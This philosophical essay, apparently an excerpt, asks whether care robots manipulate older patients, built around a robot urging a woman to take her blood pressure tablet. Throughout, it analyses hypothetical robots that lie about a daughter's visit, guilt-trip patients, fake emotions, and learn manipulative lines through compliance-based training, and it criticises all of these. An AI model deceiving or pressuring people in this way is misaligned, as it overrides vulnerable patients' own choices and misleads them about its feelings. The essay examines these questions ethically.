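Option (d) shows that this account leaves out lies that influence someone without pressure. If the woman dreads her daughter's inspections, the false warning puts pressure on her. If she would love a visit and takes the tablet so that the evening goes well, the robot has lied to change what she does but has not pressured her, so by this test it has not manipulated her. For this reason, most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

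The account also seems too broad. A doctor who won't renew a prescription until the patient has had a blood test attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusal, but few people would call that manipulative if the test is needed.

In a 2025 book, Noggle tried to cover both trickery and pressure with the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gets someone to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets them to act akratically, meaning against their own better judgement. Suppose the woman skips the tablet because it makes her dizzy, and thinks on balance that she should go on skipping it. If she takes it anyway because she can't face upsetting the robot, she makes a mistake by her own standards.

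But she might instead calmly decide that one tablet is worth taking for a quiet evening. She would then be responding sensibly to pressure the robot created. She has not obviously made a mistake, yet the robot's behavior still looks like emotional blackmail. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen is among those who doubt that pressure always works through weakness of will.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation means trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals to the person any reasons they have for it. *(Online) Manipulation* called this carelessness. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, changed the term to indifference because "careless" suggested someone lazy, and manipulators often plan with great care.

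The best support for this view is an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments, but only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win. If something else worked better, she would use that. Her arguments may be true and relevant, and she need not be hiding anything or pressuring anyone. But she still seems to be manipulating the voters, and Klenk's account explains why.

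Option (d) fails this test because a lie about a visit can't reveal any reason the woman really has. Option (c) very probably fails too, because it is hard to imagine anyone choosing that line to help her see why the tablet is worth taking. Options (a) and (b) could pass or fail, depending on why the robot uses them.

The usual objection to this account is that it is too broad. Parents often get small children into their coats by whatever means work, and Klenk agrees that this counts as manipulation. A robot that shouts "Stop!" as its owner is about to trip over the cat would presumably count as well, if its designers chose the shout for speed and gave no thought to reasons. Klenk responds that manipulation is not bad by definition, and that what parents do to young children is often permissible. This is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" a much milder word than most people think it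 is.

### Four verdicts on the evening tablet

The table assumes that the line about other people her age is true, and that the robot says each line only once.

| What the robot says | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The tablet lowers your risk of a stroke | No | No | No | Only if chosen purely because it works |
| (b) Most people your age take theirs | Yes, if the pull of conformity goes unnoticed | Only if whoever chose it thinks it irrelevant | Hardly | Only if chosen purely because it works |
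| (c) I'll be very upset if you don't | No, if she sees it for what it is | Yes, unless whoever chose it thinks she ought to feel guilty | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Your daughter is coming to check (false) | Yes | Yes | Only if she minds being checked on | Yes |

We can tell that (a) is better than (d) without a theory of manipulation. Lines (b) and (c) are harder to judge, and robots in the experiments used lines similar to both.

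Suppose the robot made (c) as open as possible by saying, "I am going to try to make you feel guilty, because guilt often works. I'll be very upset if you don't take your tablet." This passes the hidden influence test about as well as any influence could. The result of the pressure test is unchanged, because refusing has the same consequences for her as before. The declaration doesn't make her guilt any more appropriate or give her a reason to take the tablet, so it should fail the other two tests as well. It might weaken the effect, if only because it is funny. Requiring robots to disclose their techniques would therefore address hidden influence but do little about other kinds of manipulation.

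Option (b) raises a different difficulty, because whether it is manipulative can depend on why the robot says it. Two robots could tell the patient the same true sentence about people her age, one because she has wondered aloud whether anyone else takes so many pills, and the other because a trial found that the sentence got 8% more tablets taken. She may respond to both in the same way. On Klenk's account, and probably on Noggle's, only the second robot's use of the sentence is manipulative. An inspector with complete transcripts of both conversations might not be able to tell which is which, and would need to know why each robot said it.

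The Bristol robot's claim to share people's taste for outdoor exercise was trickery, because the robot had no such taste. The claim also fails the indifference test, because the similarity was a cue meant to work without anyone weighing an argument. It put no pressure on anyone, and whether it was hidden depends on how many participants saw through it. On most of these accounts, then, one of the two most effective conversations in that experiment was manipulative, although it only led people to turn a healthy wrist some extra times.

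Cohen thinks it is a mistake to look for a single test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with clear cases at one end and no sharp boundary. An influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a mechanism. Features that increase the resemblance include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Option (d) would be close to the clear cases and (a) far from them. This account fits how people talk about manipulation, but it gives designers little help with (b), which would fall somewhere in the middle.

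### Can a robot manipulate without intending to?

Noggle's 1996 account and the hidden influence account both require the manipulator to have an intention, and it isn't clear that a robot has any. One answer is to look for the intention in the people behind the robot. Dreiman takes this approach in *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit*, arguing that any agency a care robot shows comes from the humans who built and programmed it.

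This test works well for a robot with a script. For example, people can ask the company that wrote Hyodol's line about waiting all day for Grandma what the line is meant to do. The test can also work for deployers, such as a care home that switches on a "firm" setting because residents keep refusing lunch.

This test works less well for a robot that learns. Suppose a company has ten thousand robots in people's homes trying out different reminders, and it trains the system to prefer those that most often lead to an opened tablet box. By trial and error, the system arrives at "I'll be very upset if you don't", which nobody at the company wrote. It then uses that line most in the homes where it works best, which may well be the loneliest ones. The engineers wanted people to take their medicine and never thought of using guilt.

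In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) try to clarify how to define and measure manipulation that a system's designers never intended. Requiring intention would exclude the woman's case, even though she would be in the same position if a person had chosen the line to play on her guilt. But dropping the requirement altogether would include too much, as an example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) shows. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but clearly hasn't manipulated him.

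The Cardiff piece adds a condition to deal with this. A behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and if that tendency is part of why the behaviour exists. The stranger's face would look the same whatever its effect on Daniel, but the robot's guilt line is in its repertoire because guilt gets people to open their tablet boxes. If the robot's motor happened to whine in a way that made the woman feel sorry for it, that would not be manipulation unless training had kept the whine because it had that effect.

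Klenk's account can also apply without intentions. In the 2024 version, whether an influence is manipulative depends on its function and on whether the aim of revealing reasons helps to explain the choice of method. Klenk's example is the YouTube algorithm that picks the next video. Its function is to keep people watching, and its choices do not depend on whether viewers have a reason to watch.

These two accounts differ when the compliance-trained robot says something sensible. Suppose the reminder that works best with this woman is the true one about strokes. The Cardiff philosophers would not object to it, because it appeals to her reasoning. On Klenk's view it is still manipulative, because the system chose it only for its effect, as the politician did with her sound arguments.

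Klenk's verdict that this robot is manipulative has some merit, though it may seem perverse when the robot is telling a patient the truth about her medicine. The robot tells her the truth tonight because the truth is working. If her response weakens next month, it will switch to whatever works better, including the false story about her daughter. Someone who heard only tonight's conversation would not know this. Klenk's test therefore seems better for judging a system, and the Cardiff test for judging a particular statement. Klenk does admit that the account risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

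Another possible test still requires an intention on the designer's part, but a weaker one. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, combined with recklessness about how. This describes much work with language models fairly well. In the physiotherapy dialogues, researchers told the model to be assertive and left the wording to it. A company that did the same with real patients would have a definite aim but might have given little thought to the means.

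Baron's standard usefully identifies somebody who could have acted differently. But a careful company might test its robot thoroughly and still miss a guilt trip that appears only after months in one person's home. The robot would be doing the same thing to the patient even though no one had been reckless. It therefore seems best to separate whether the robot's behaviour is manipulative, which depends on how the influence works and why it is there, from who should answer for it. The Cardiff University piece does this by identifying the algorithm as the manipulator and giving companies the duty to take precautions before releasing it.

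In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly propose letting courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes, based on a set of factors, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. If care robots come to run on such agents, it will be harder to defend the assumption that only the people behind a robot can have intentions.

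In one respect, a machine is easier to judge than a person. Noggle points out that to tell whether someone is manipulating, one has to know what they believe, what they think the other person ought to feel, and what effect they expect to have. This is nearly impossible to know about strangers. But the company that trained those ten thousand robots has a written record of what it rewarded. If it rewarded only opened tablet boxes, that is strong evidence of indifference, even before a robot speaks to a patient. A robot that runs on a general-purpose language model is harder to judge, because the model was trained for many purposes, and instructing it to give honest reasons doesn't guarantee that it will.

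### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria plausibly manipulative but say it may still be justified. In their view, a greater benefit may outweigh the harm of manipulation. Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator could manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb was, most people would want the interrogator to do it.

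A weaker view is that manipulation is wrong only *prima facie*. There is a presumption against it, but in some situations, such as feints in football, the presumption disappears and nothing counts against the act. Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all and that the rest is wrong to a degree that other considerations may outweigh.

If a guilt trip is always wrong to some degree, the robot should first look for another way to get the woman to take her tablet, even if skipping it could lead to a stroke. The obvious way is to ask her why she skips it. The chemotherapy patient whom Babel and colleagues imagined is a harder case, because the robot may have no other options left.

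The good result does not settle whether the persuasion was wrong. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone, since that would mean there was never anything wrong with manipulating people for their own benefit. Massimo Renzo's account, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, closely fits the woman who takes her tablet every night for a year to spare the robot's feelings. For Renzo, manipulation can consist in getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The woman has a good reason to take the tablet, because it lowers her risk of a stroke, but that reason has played no part in what she does, so she may well stop if the robot breaks down.

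*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for objecting to manipulation. One is Kantian respect for people's dignity and agency. The other is welfare, because manipulation replaces a person's own choice with that of an outsider who probably knows less about her life. The woman knows why she skips her tablets and the robot does not. If they make her dizzy on the way to the bathroom at night, guilting her into taking them could put her at risk of a fall and keep her doctor from learning about the side effect. So even someone who cares only about her health has a reason to prefer asking her why she skips them to making her feel guilty.

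Dreiman appears stricter, listing as a rule for care robots that manipulation is never morally justified. But Dreiman uses a dictionary definition of manipulation as changing something "by artful or unfair means so as to serve one's purpose", and explains the rule as a ban on using older people merely as a means to one's own ends. The definition already includes much of what makes manipulation wrong. A robot that guilt-trips a patient purely for the patient's own good might not break the rule.

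In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is not even *pro tanto* wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Cohen counts a lot of ordinary tact as manipulation, including people's small efforts to put one another at ease. A robot that tells a nervous patient it is looking forward to working with them would be doing much the same.

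Philosophers still disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation. De Marco and Davies write in *Manipulation*, their editorial for the debate, that the Journal of Practical Ethics planned an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 and a second issue of commentaries for March 2027. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define manipulation. If the definition includes tact, manipulation can hardly be bad in general.

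An influence can pass every test and still be objectionable. Noggle notes that a sincere counsellor may be pushy or cruel, or may fail to respect someone's right to reject advice. The gentle but persistent robot in the physiotherapy dialogues might be an example.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong when it infringes some other right that the person has, and never simply because it is manipulation. This is easy to apply to the lie about the daughter, if people have a right not to be lied to. It is less clear which right the robot infringes when it says it will be upset. If the woman had told the robot in January that it could make her feel guilty about her tablets without limit, it would be difficult to name any right that it infringed.

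## Whose health goal it is: consent, paternalism and nudging

Suppose the woman did tell her robot in January that it could make her feel guilty about not taking her tablets. By June she is tired of this and tells it to stop. Whether the robot may carry on depends partly on whose goal it is pursuing. She may want to take the tablets but find it difficult, or it may be other people who want her to take them.

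In *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, Jacobs (2019) sets three conditions for acceptable persuasion by a device or an app. The technology must not block or significantly burden the user's other options. The user must know that it is trying to persuade her, and by what means. She must share the outcome it is aiming for. Within these limits, Jacobs allows a good deal, including playing on emotions and peer pressure.

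Read strictly, the condition about goals would stop a robot from mentioning strokes to persuade a woman to take a tablet she doesn't want, because she doesn't share the goal of taking it. Any decent doctor would mention them. She may dislike the tablet and still want to avoid a stroke, in which case the robot is appealing to a goal of her own. But nearly everyone wants to stay healthy in some general way, so a company could defend almost any pressure on these grounds. The goal seems to be hers only if she would still choose it after weighing the drawbacks of pursuing it, including any dizziness from the tablet.

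A patient can act voluntarily without pursuing her own goal. In *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, Smids (2012) calls voluntariness the most important ethical question about such technology, and assesses it by whether outside influences control the user and whether she acts intentionally. A woman who takes her tablet to spare the robot's feelings knows what the robot is doing and intends to swallow the tablet, so her act is arguably voluntary, but the goal may still be someone else's.

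### A patient who asked to be pushed

The request in January is the strongest justification for a pushy robot. People often make such arrangements, such as asking a friend to drag them to the gym. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

Jacobs would not let a request bind users that tightly, because they must be able to withdraw consent easily at any time. One objection is that people must persist to change their habits, and an easy exit makes that harder. Jacobs accepts this but puts consent first. People also change after they agree to something, which is especially likely with a technology designed to change them.

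If every "no" cancelled the request, though, the request would be useless, since she made it for the evenings when she would say no. It seems reasonable to treat "not tonight" differently from "stop doing this". If she says "not tonight", the robot can remind her of the reasons she gave in January and ask once more. If she tells it to stop, she has withdrawn the request. If she says the tablet has begun to make her dizzy, the request doesn't cover this, because she didn't know about the dizziness when she made it.

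A short delay could give the request a little more force. She might agree in January that if she tells the robot to stop the guilt trips, it will stop the next morning. Waiting one evening is a mild imposition, but a robot that could make her wait a month would have taken the decision away from her. Ulysses needed to be tied up only until his ship had passed the Sirens, whereas people often take blood pressure tablets for life.

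Even a goal that a patient has chosen for herself can be bad for her. Jacobs imagines Elisa, a woman in her early twenties with exercise bulimia, a compulsion to burn off calories by exercising too much. Elisa chooses to use MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app that gives out badges and lets users compare their achievements. She shares the app's goal of losing weight, but using it makes her illness worse. Jacobs cites research in which people with eating disorders used this app widely and felt that it contributed to their symptoms. A care robot that checked only whether its owner had asked to be pushed would also have pushed Elisa to lose weight.

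### Consent to the tablet but not to the tactics

Many patients probably accept their treatment without having any view on how a robot should encourage them to follow it. Jacobs argues that valid consent has to cover four things separately:

- the goal, such as taking medicine more reliably;
- the persuasive techniques, such as having users monitor their own behaviour;
- the individual interactions, such as a flashing light or up to five messages a day;
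- the company's storage and use of the person's data.

According to the philosopher Onora O'Neill, people need a limited amount of accurate and relevant information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to change their minds. Jacobs adds that the information must be easy to understand, because a confusing form can make a vulnerable person feel inadequate.

By this standard, a woman who agrees to take a blood pressure tablet has agreed only to the goal. The robot needs her separate consent before it tells her how upset it will be if she doesn't take it. Her permission in January to use guilt "without limit" is also doubtful. If the robot runs on a language model, she can't know in advance what she is allowing it to say. She could still consent to kinds of influence, for example by accepting facts and reminders but ruling out talk of feelings.

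She also has to trust different people for each kind of consent. In *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, Nickel and Spahn distinguish trust in a persuasive technology from trust in the people who design, produce and deploy it. A patient may trust the doctor who prescribed the tablet and know nothing about the company that wrote the robot's lines. They also distinguish symmetrical from asymmetrical communication. A robot that can argue for a tablet every evening, but whose position the patient's arguments can't change, looks like a clear case of asymmetrical communication.

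Agreeing to let a machine persuade you is also a bigger commitment than agreeing to let a nurse do it. As Jacobs points out, a computer doesn't get tired or discouraged, and it can be in the bedroom or bathroom, where people wouldn't allow a human persuader.

### A refusal with full capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Clinicians commonly look for four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. A patient can have all four and still make a choice her doctor thinks is foolish. If she knows that untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke, accepts that this could happen to her, and still prefers to skip a tablet that makes her dizzy, she has the capacity to refuse it.

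Paternalism is overriding or steering someone's choice for their own good. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin use the common distinction between weak and strong paternalism. Weak paternalism prevents people from harming themselves when they would presumably have chosen differently if they had known more or been competent. Strong paternalism, such as a law requiring motorcycle helmets, protects people against their own voluntary choices and so needs a stronger justification.

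Weak paternalism gives the robot a reason to check whether the woman knows what the tablet is for. Once it has confirmed that she does, that reason no longer applies. If it keeps pressing her, it needs a strong paternalist justification for interfering when she is risking her own health in her own home.

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, tested what people think of a robot in this position. They gave 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, one of eight versions of a short story set in 2035. Lena, a human nurse in half the versions and a nursing robot in the other half, looks after Mrs M. at home. Mrs M. has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then either accepts the refusal or tells Mrs M. that she will have to take the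 medicine.

The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale, combining the nurse and the robot.

| Rating of Lena | Accepts the refusal | Puts health first |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but only the one for warmth was large. The gain in trustworthiness appeared only when Lena talked about the benefits of the medicine. When she talked about the harm of going without it, people trusted her equally whether or not she accepted the refusal.

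People found the robot's behaviour about as acceptable as the nurse's. They rated the robot slightly less warm and held it much less responsible for what it did (3.30 against 4.44). Soares and colleagues adapted their story from experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which people judged forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human nurse. So people may object more to force when a robot uses it, but object to robots and humans alike when they won't accept a patient's refusal.

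The participants were rating a character in a story, and few of them were in a position like Mrs M.'s. Their average age was 39, and only 11.5% had ever needed care, although 44% had provided it at home. People who imagine themselves as the caregiver may find insistence more reassuring than the patient would. The small gain in trust could also mislead designers. A company that adjusted its robot to raise trust scores could end up with one that overrules competent patients, even though the same participants considered this less acceptable.

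### The case for nudging and the case against

A nudge seems to influence a competent patient without overruling her, since she can still say no. Borenstein and Arkin find the case for nudging people towards their own good plausible at first glance. People are forgetful, distracted and sometimes irrational. Many employees fail to join a pension scheme that would give them free money, because joining takes trivial effort. Cash machines return the card before the money so that customers don't leave the card behind, and hardly anyone resents this.

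Borenstein and Arkin also see an advantage in robots over human nudgers, because the owner could choose which nudges the robot may use. For example, a woman could turn off her robot's sighs, which she can't do with her daughter's.

One objection is that good motives may not justify interfering with a rational person's choices, even subtly. Another is that people will misuse any technique that works, as marketers and political campaigns already do. Borenstein and Arkin also doubt that negative nudges work well. A robot that keeps asking its owner not to smoke may anger the owner, who may then avoid the robot.

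Whether a nudge respects a patient seems to depend on why she isn't already doing what it encourages. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (Nordgren, 2017) quotes a definition of medical nudging as interfering to "preempt the gap between patient preference and medical recommendation". If a patient skips her tablet because she forgets, a remark from the robot as she pours a glass of water helps her do what she wants. If she has thought about it and decided against the tablet, the same remark is an attempt to bypass her decision while she is thinking about something else. To distinguish these cases, the robot needs information about why she skips the tablet.

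How much control the owner has also matters. Borenstein and Arkin describe three arrangements:

- With *opt in*, the robot nudges only if its owner has chosen this.
- With *opt out*, it nudges until the owner turns the nudges off. Because people tend to stay with whatever setting they are given, more of them would get medication reminders, and they might be better off.
- With *no way out*, the owner can't turn the nudges off at all.

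Under an opt-out system, people may feel that the technology controls them, and they may stop thinking about what it suggests. *Autonomy-Respectful E-Coaching Systems* (2020), a doctoral dissertation from Utrecht University, is about this kind of complacency, in which users no longer check a coach's suggestions against their own goals and values.

The usual argument for giving people no way to opt out is that it protects society, as with speed limiters in cars. This might justify compulsory reminders for someone with infectious tuberculosis, but not for someone taking blood pressure tablets, because skipping those mainly endangers the patient.

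### When capacity comes and goes

Nordgren, whose advice is mainly for home-care professionals, notes that the competence of a person with dementia often varies over time and from one task to another. A patient might understand a question about her tablets after breakfast but not in the evening, when the robot asks it.

Her refusal may also have several causes. She may not have understood the question, or "no" may be the easiest answer. Nordgren adds that she may be reacting to someone who pushed too hard or spoke to her as if she were a small child, or that she may want some privacy. These last three are sensible reasons to refuse, and if she is refusing because someone pushed too hard, more pushing would make the problem worse.

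Nordgren's default is to accept a refusal of care from a person with dementia, since many things can wait a day. When medicine, food or washing can't wait, professionals and close family should agree that overcoming the refusal is in the person's best interests, and agree on how to do it. They should consider what the person wanted before developing dementia, but neither past nor present wishes automatically take priority. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body that Nordgren quotes, would weigh how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it is causing.

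If the woman later developed dementia, her request in January would be evidence of her earlier wishes, but it wouldn't settle the matter. If the robot reduced her to tears every evening, her distress would count against following the request. Nordgren reasons that people who refuse medicine now usually took it before they became ill, so their refusal conflicts with their earlier preferences. But this woman was already skipping her tablets, so her refusal would be consistent with her earlier preferences.

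If the caregivers do decide to overcome a refusal, Nordgren lists eight methods, running from mild to severe.

| Method | Example | When it may be justified |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised information | Explaining at the person's own level | May be enough in mild dementia |
| Rephrasing the question | "This is fine, isn't it?" | As above |
| Rational persuasion | Saying why eating matters | As above |
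| Nudging | Mentioning the lovely weather and the roses when suggesting a walk | Can be justified, as it leaves the choice open |
| Incentive | Ice cream after the shower | Mild or moderate dementia if only tempting; some severe cases if hard to refuse |
| Appeal to authority | "This is doctor's orders" | Some cases of more advanced dementia |
| Deception | Hiding crushed pills in food | Probably not in mild dementia |
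| Coercion | Taking someone with a fracture to hospital against their will | A last option, for urgent and essential care in the most advanced dementia |

The order is debatable in places. Nordgren says that rephrasing a question exerts no pressure and fully respects autonomy. But "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?" is a leading question, and if the person never liked it, it also contains a false claim. The list places deception before coercion, yet someone being taken to hospital knows it and can object, while someone eating crushed pills hidden in yoghurt can't.

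A natural rule to draw from the list is that caregivers must try a milder method before a more severe one. Nordgren never states this as a general rule, but does call coercion a last option and says that it should be as minimal as possible. The rule would stop a hurried care worker from going straight to "doctor's orders". But a robot programmed to move one step down the list after each refusal would respond to every "no" with more pressure, and could go from mentioning the roses to invoking the doctor in a couple of minutes. The rule is safe for a robot only if the robot stops at an early step and leaves anything stronger to a person who can judge whether the refusal should stand.

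Nordgren is stricter about pressing people to accept the technology itself, because food and medicine are essential while most assistive devices are only useful extras. Information, persuasion and nudging are acceptable ways to get someone to accept a robot, and incentives and appeals to authority may be. Deception and coercion are not, because human caregivers could help instead. If a patient refuses to have the robot in her bedroom and a nurse could bring her tablets, her need for medicine does not justify forcing the robot on her.

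There is less agreement about fall detectors. Nordgren thinks it might even be justified to deceive or coerce someone who falls very often, for example by laying a nicer new floor without mentioning the sensors in it. Hiding a GPS tracker in the shoes of someone who gets lost is harder to justify, because someone could walk with them instead.

### When the goal is someone else's

The suggestion that someone could go along on the walk assumes that someone is available. Leineweber and colleagues say the shortage of care workers is one of the main reasons for the interest in care robots, and note that Japan subsidises care facilities that buy them. In a care home with two people on the night shift, a robot might encourage residents to be in bed by seven. The robot can truthfully say that sleep is good for them. But the home chose seven because of its staffing, and a resident who likes to stay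 up until ten is refusing the home's timetable rather than a health goal.

Nordgren accepts that cost matters when governments plan care, but argues that nobody should pressure individual patients to use technology for reasons unrelated to their own needs. A patient who has outlived her friends may have no personal contact except the care worker's visits. She could reasonably refuse a robot's reminders because she would rather a person came.

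Families also have their own goals. Jacobs imagines Miriam, who is 88, lives alone and has trouble remembering her medicines. Her pill bottle has a cap that lights up when a dose is due, and if she agrees, the company can send her family and clinicians a report on her doses. Miriam depends on them, so she may not feel able to refuse. She also knows that they might use the report to decide that she belongs in a nursing home. The bottle helps her remember her medicine, but it may leave her feeling more powerless.

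Paternalism aims at the good of the person being influenced, so if the woman's robot urges her to take her tablet mainly so that her daughter can stop worrying, this isn't even paternalism. Borenstein and Arkin consider nudging people for someone else's benefit ethically less clear than nudging them for their own. The robot could still tell her that her daughter worries, if that is true, since it may matter to her. Presenting the daughter's peace of mind as a medical reason would be less honest.

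When an employer or insurer provides the technology, the person may also be penalised for refusing to use it. Jacobs gives the example of an employee who stops using a persuasive device that her employer paid for and then has to repay the cost. An insurer could similarly supply a free robot and take it away from clients who skip too many tablets. The tablets might be just as good for a lonely client as before, but the prospect of losing the robot's conversation would give her a reason to take them that has nothing to do with her blood pressure.

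## False impressions of the robot's feelings and abilities

The line "I'll be very upset if you don't" gives the woman a reason to take her tablet only if the robot can be upset. Most people who write about care robots assume that it can't, in which case she is taking the tablet to protect feelings the robot doesn't have.

The robot displays an emotion through its words, and perhaps also through a lowered head and a slower voice, and the patient takes this as a sign that it has feelings. People owe some consideration to anyone they can hurt, so refusing the tablet now seems unkind, and taking it becomes a favour to the robot. Believing that the robot cares about her can also influence her less noticeably, because she has less reason to check advice from someone who means well.

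She may also worry about losing the robot's affection. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaching for older adults, cites a concern that some people may fear their robot will forget them while they are away. Someone with that fear has a reason unrelated to her health to please the robot.

### Whether the comfort rests on a delusion

In 2002, when the main examples of robot companions were toy dogs, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The march of the robot dogs* that owners can benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they "systematically delude themselves" about their relationship with it. He argued that this breaches a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that designers who presuppose or encourage the delusion act unethically.

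In 2006 Sparrow and Sparrow made a similar charge against robot companions and carers. Coeckelbergh (2018) quotes them as calling a failure to see the world accurately "itself a (minor) moral failure".

This argument seems harsh on the patient, since it implies that a lonely widow who enjoys her doll's greeting is doing something slightly wrong. A lower risk of stroke would also easily outweigh such a minor failure, so the argument gives her little reason to give up a robot that gets her to take her tablets. The charge against designers is stronger, because they create the illusion on purpose and are paid for it.

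Sparrow's argument also depends on the factual claim that the benefit requires the delusion. Anthony Niemiec says of his ElliQ that "it's like you have somebody living with you", and the word "like" suggests that he knows nobody is. Coeckelbergh compares such illusions to a magic show, which the magician and the audience create together. The audience can enjoy the show while knowing that the magic isn't real.

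That seems a fair description of many people's dealings with a talking robot. But unlike a magician, a robot that says it will be upset if the woman doesn't take her medicine is asking her to act as if the trick were real.

### Deception that nobody intended

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey look at deception from the perspective of the person deceived, and argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody meant it to. One of their examples is the peppered moth, whose black form is harder for predators to see in polluted places, although the moth doesn't intend to deceive them. Similarly, if a patient comes to believe that her robot cares about her, the robot has deceived her, even if its designers only wanted it to be pleasant company.

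The philosophers Sorell and Draper use a stricter standard, counting a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into thinking it is a real human or animal. The woman knows that her robot is a machine, so by this standard she is probably not deceived. But she could still wrongly believe that the machine gets upset, and the line exploits that belief.

The Sharkeys argue that whether a deception is wrong depends on its likely effects on individuals and society, not on the deceiver's intentions. They worry that an older person who believes a robot is fond of her may neglect other people, become anxious about the robot or confide in it without knowing who else will hear. Her relatives may decide that the robot meets her need for company and visit less often. The Sharkeys also warn that people who overestimate what a robot understands may leave it decisions that it cannot make.

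This standard is more practical than Sparrow's because it permits harmless fun and gives researchers something to measure. One weakness is that some of the harms don't come from the deception. A daughter might visit less often even if the robot said every day that it felt nothing. Another is that the standard permits the deception if the woman takes her tablets for a year to spare the robot's feelings and comes to no harm. Renzo's complaint that she was led to do the right thing for the wrong reason would still apply.

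### Whether a displayed feeling is false

Sparrow and the Sharkeys assume that the robot's feelings aren't real. Danaher asks how anyone would know. He can feel his own love for his partner, but she can only judge it by how he behaves. His theory, *ethical behaviourism*, applies the same standard to machines. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating it as though it does.

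Danaher answers the objection that a robot lacks the right kind of brain or body by pointing to people with hydrocephalus who lack much of the usual brain tissue. Some of them behave much like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings after seeing a scan. He adds that when it is unclear who deserves moral consideration, it is safer to include too many beings than too few. His claim is only about evidence, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are.

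Danaher mainly argues against the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who wrote that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". He thinks an emotional signal isn't false merely because a robot sends it, but it can still mislead if the rest of the robot's behaviour doesn't fit. Eyes painted on a robot don't show that it can see, but a gaze that follows people around the room and accurate remarks about their clothes are good evidence that it can. A robot that professes affection and then acts against its owner's interests may be a false friend.

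Suppose the robot says it would be upset if the woman refused the tablet, but when she refuses, it cheerfully offers her the weather forecast. Its behaviour doesn't match what it said, so by Danaher's test the claim was probably deceptive. But the company could fix the inconsistency by making the robot act upset until bedtime, which would improve its result on the test while treating the woman worse.

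In *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, Musiał (2023) objects that Danaher's approach makes it impossible to determine whether a robot has given a false impression of its feelings or abilities in a particular case. To call a signal false, we have to compare it with what it is supposed to signal. If we can compare it only with more behaviour, a sufficiently thorough fake passes as genuine. Danaher can reply that we also judge other people only by their behaviour, and still manage to tell when they are deceiving us.

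But we know more about where a robot's behaviour comes from. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation, so it can't look at behaviour alone. This seems right. The best explanation of a dog's whimper is usually that the dog is in pain or distress. When a robot says "I'll be very upset", the best explanation is that somebody wrote the line, or that a training process kept it because it got patients to open their tablet boxes, and neither explanation requires the robot to feel anything.

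Even if Danaher were right, the robot's line could still be manipulative. The physician in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example really would be upset if the patient refused the drug, but using this to pressure the patient into taking it was still manipulation.

A robot's emotional display can also influence someone who holds no false belief about it. Danaher discusses the work of Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who argue that humanlike cues trigger immediate emotional reactions, even in people who have no theory about what is going on inside the robot. Similarly, people cry when a film character dies without thinking that the actor has died. If the woman's guilt works this way, correcting her beliefs about the robot won't necessarily remove it.

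### Eight sessions with an emotional robot

Philosophers have debated emotional deception far more than researchers have measured it. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the few studies that followed older adults over time. People in two retirement villages met a Pepper robot twice a week for four weeks. In each session, which lasted five to eight minutes, the robot told them about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient and Modern Worlds.

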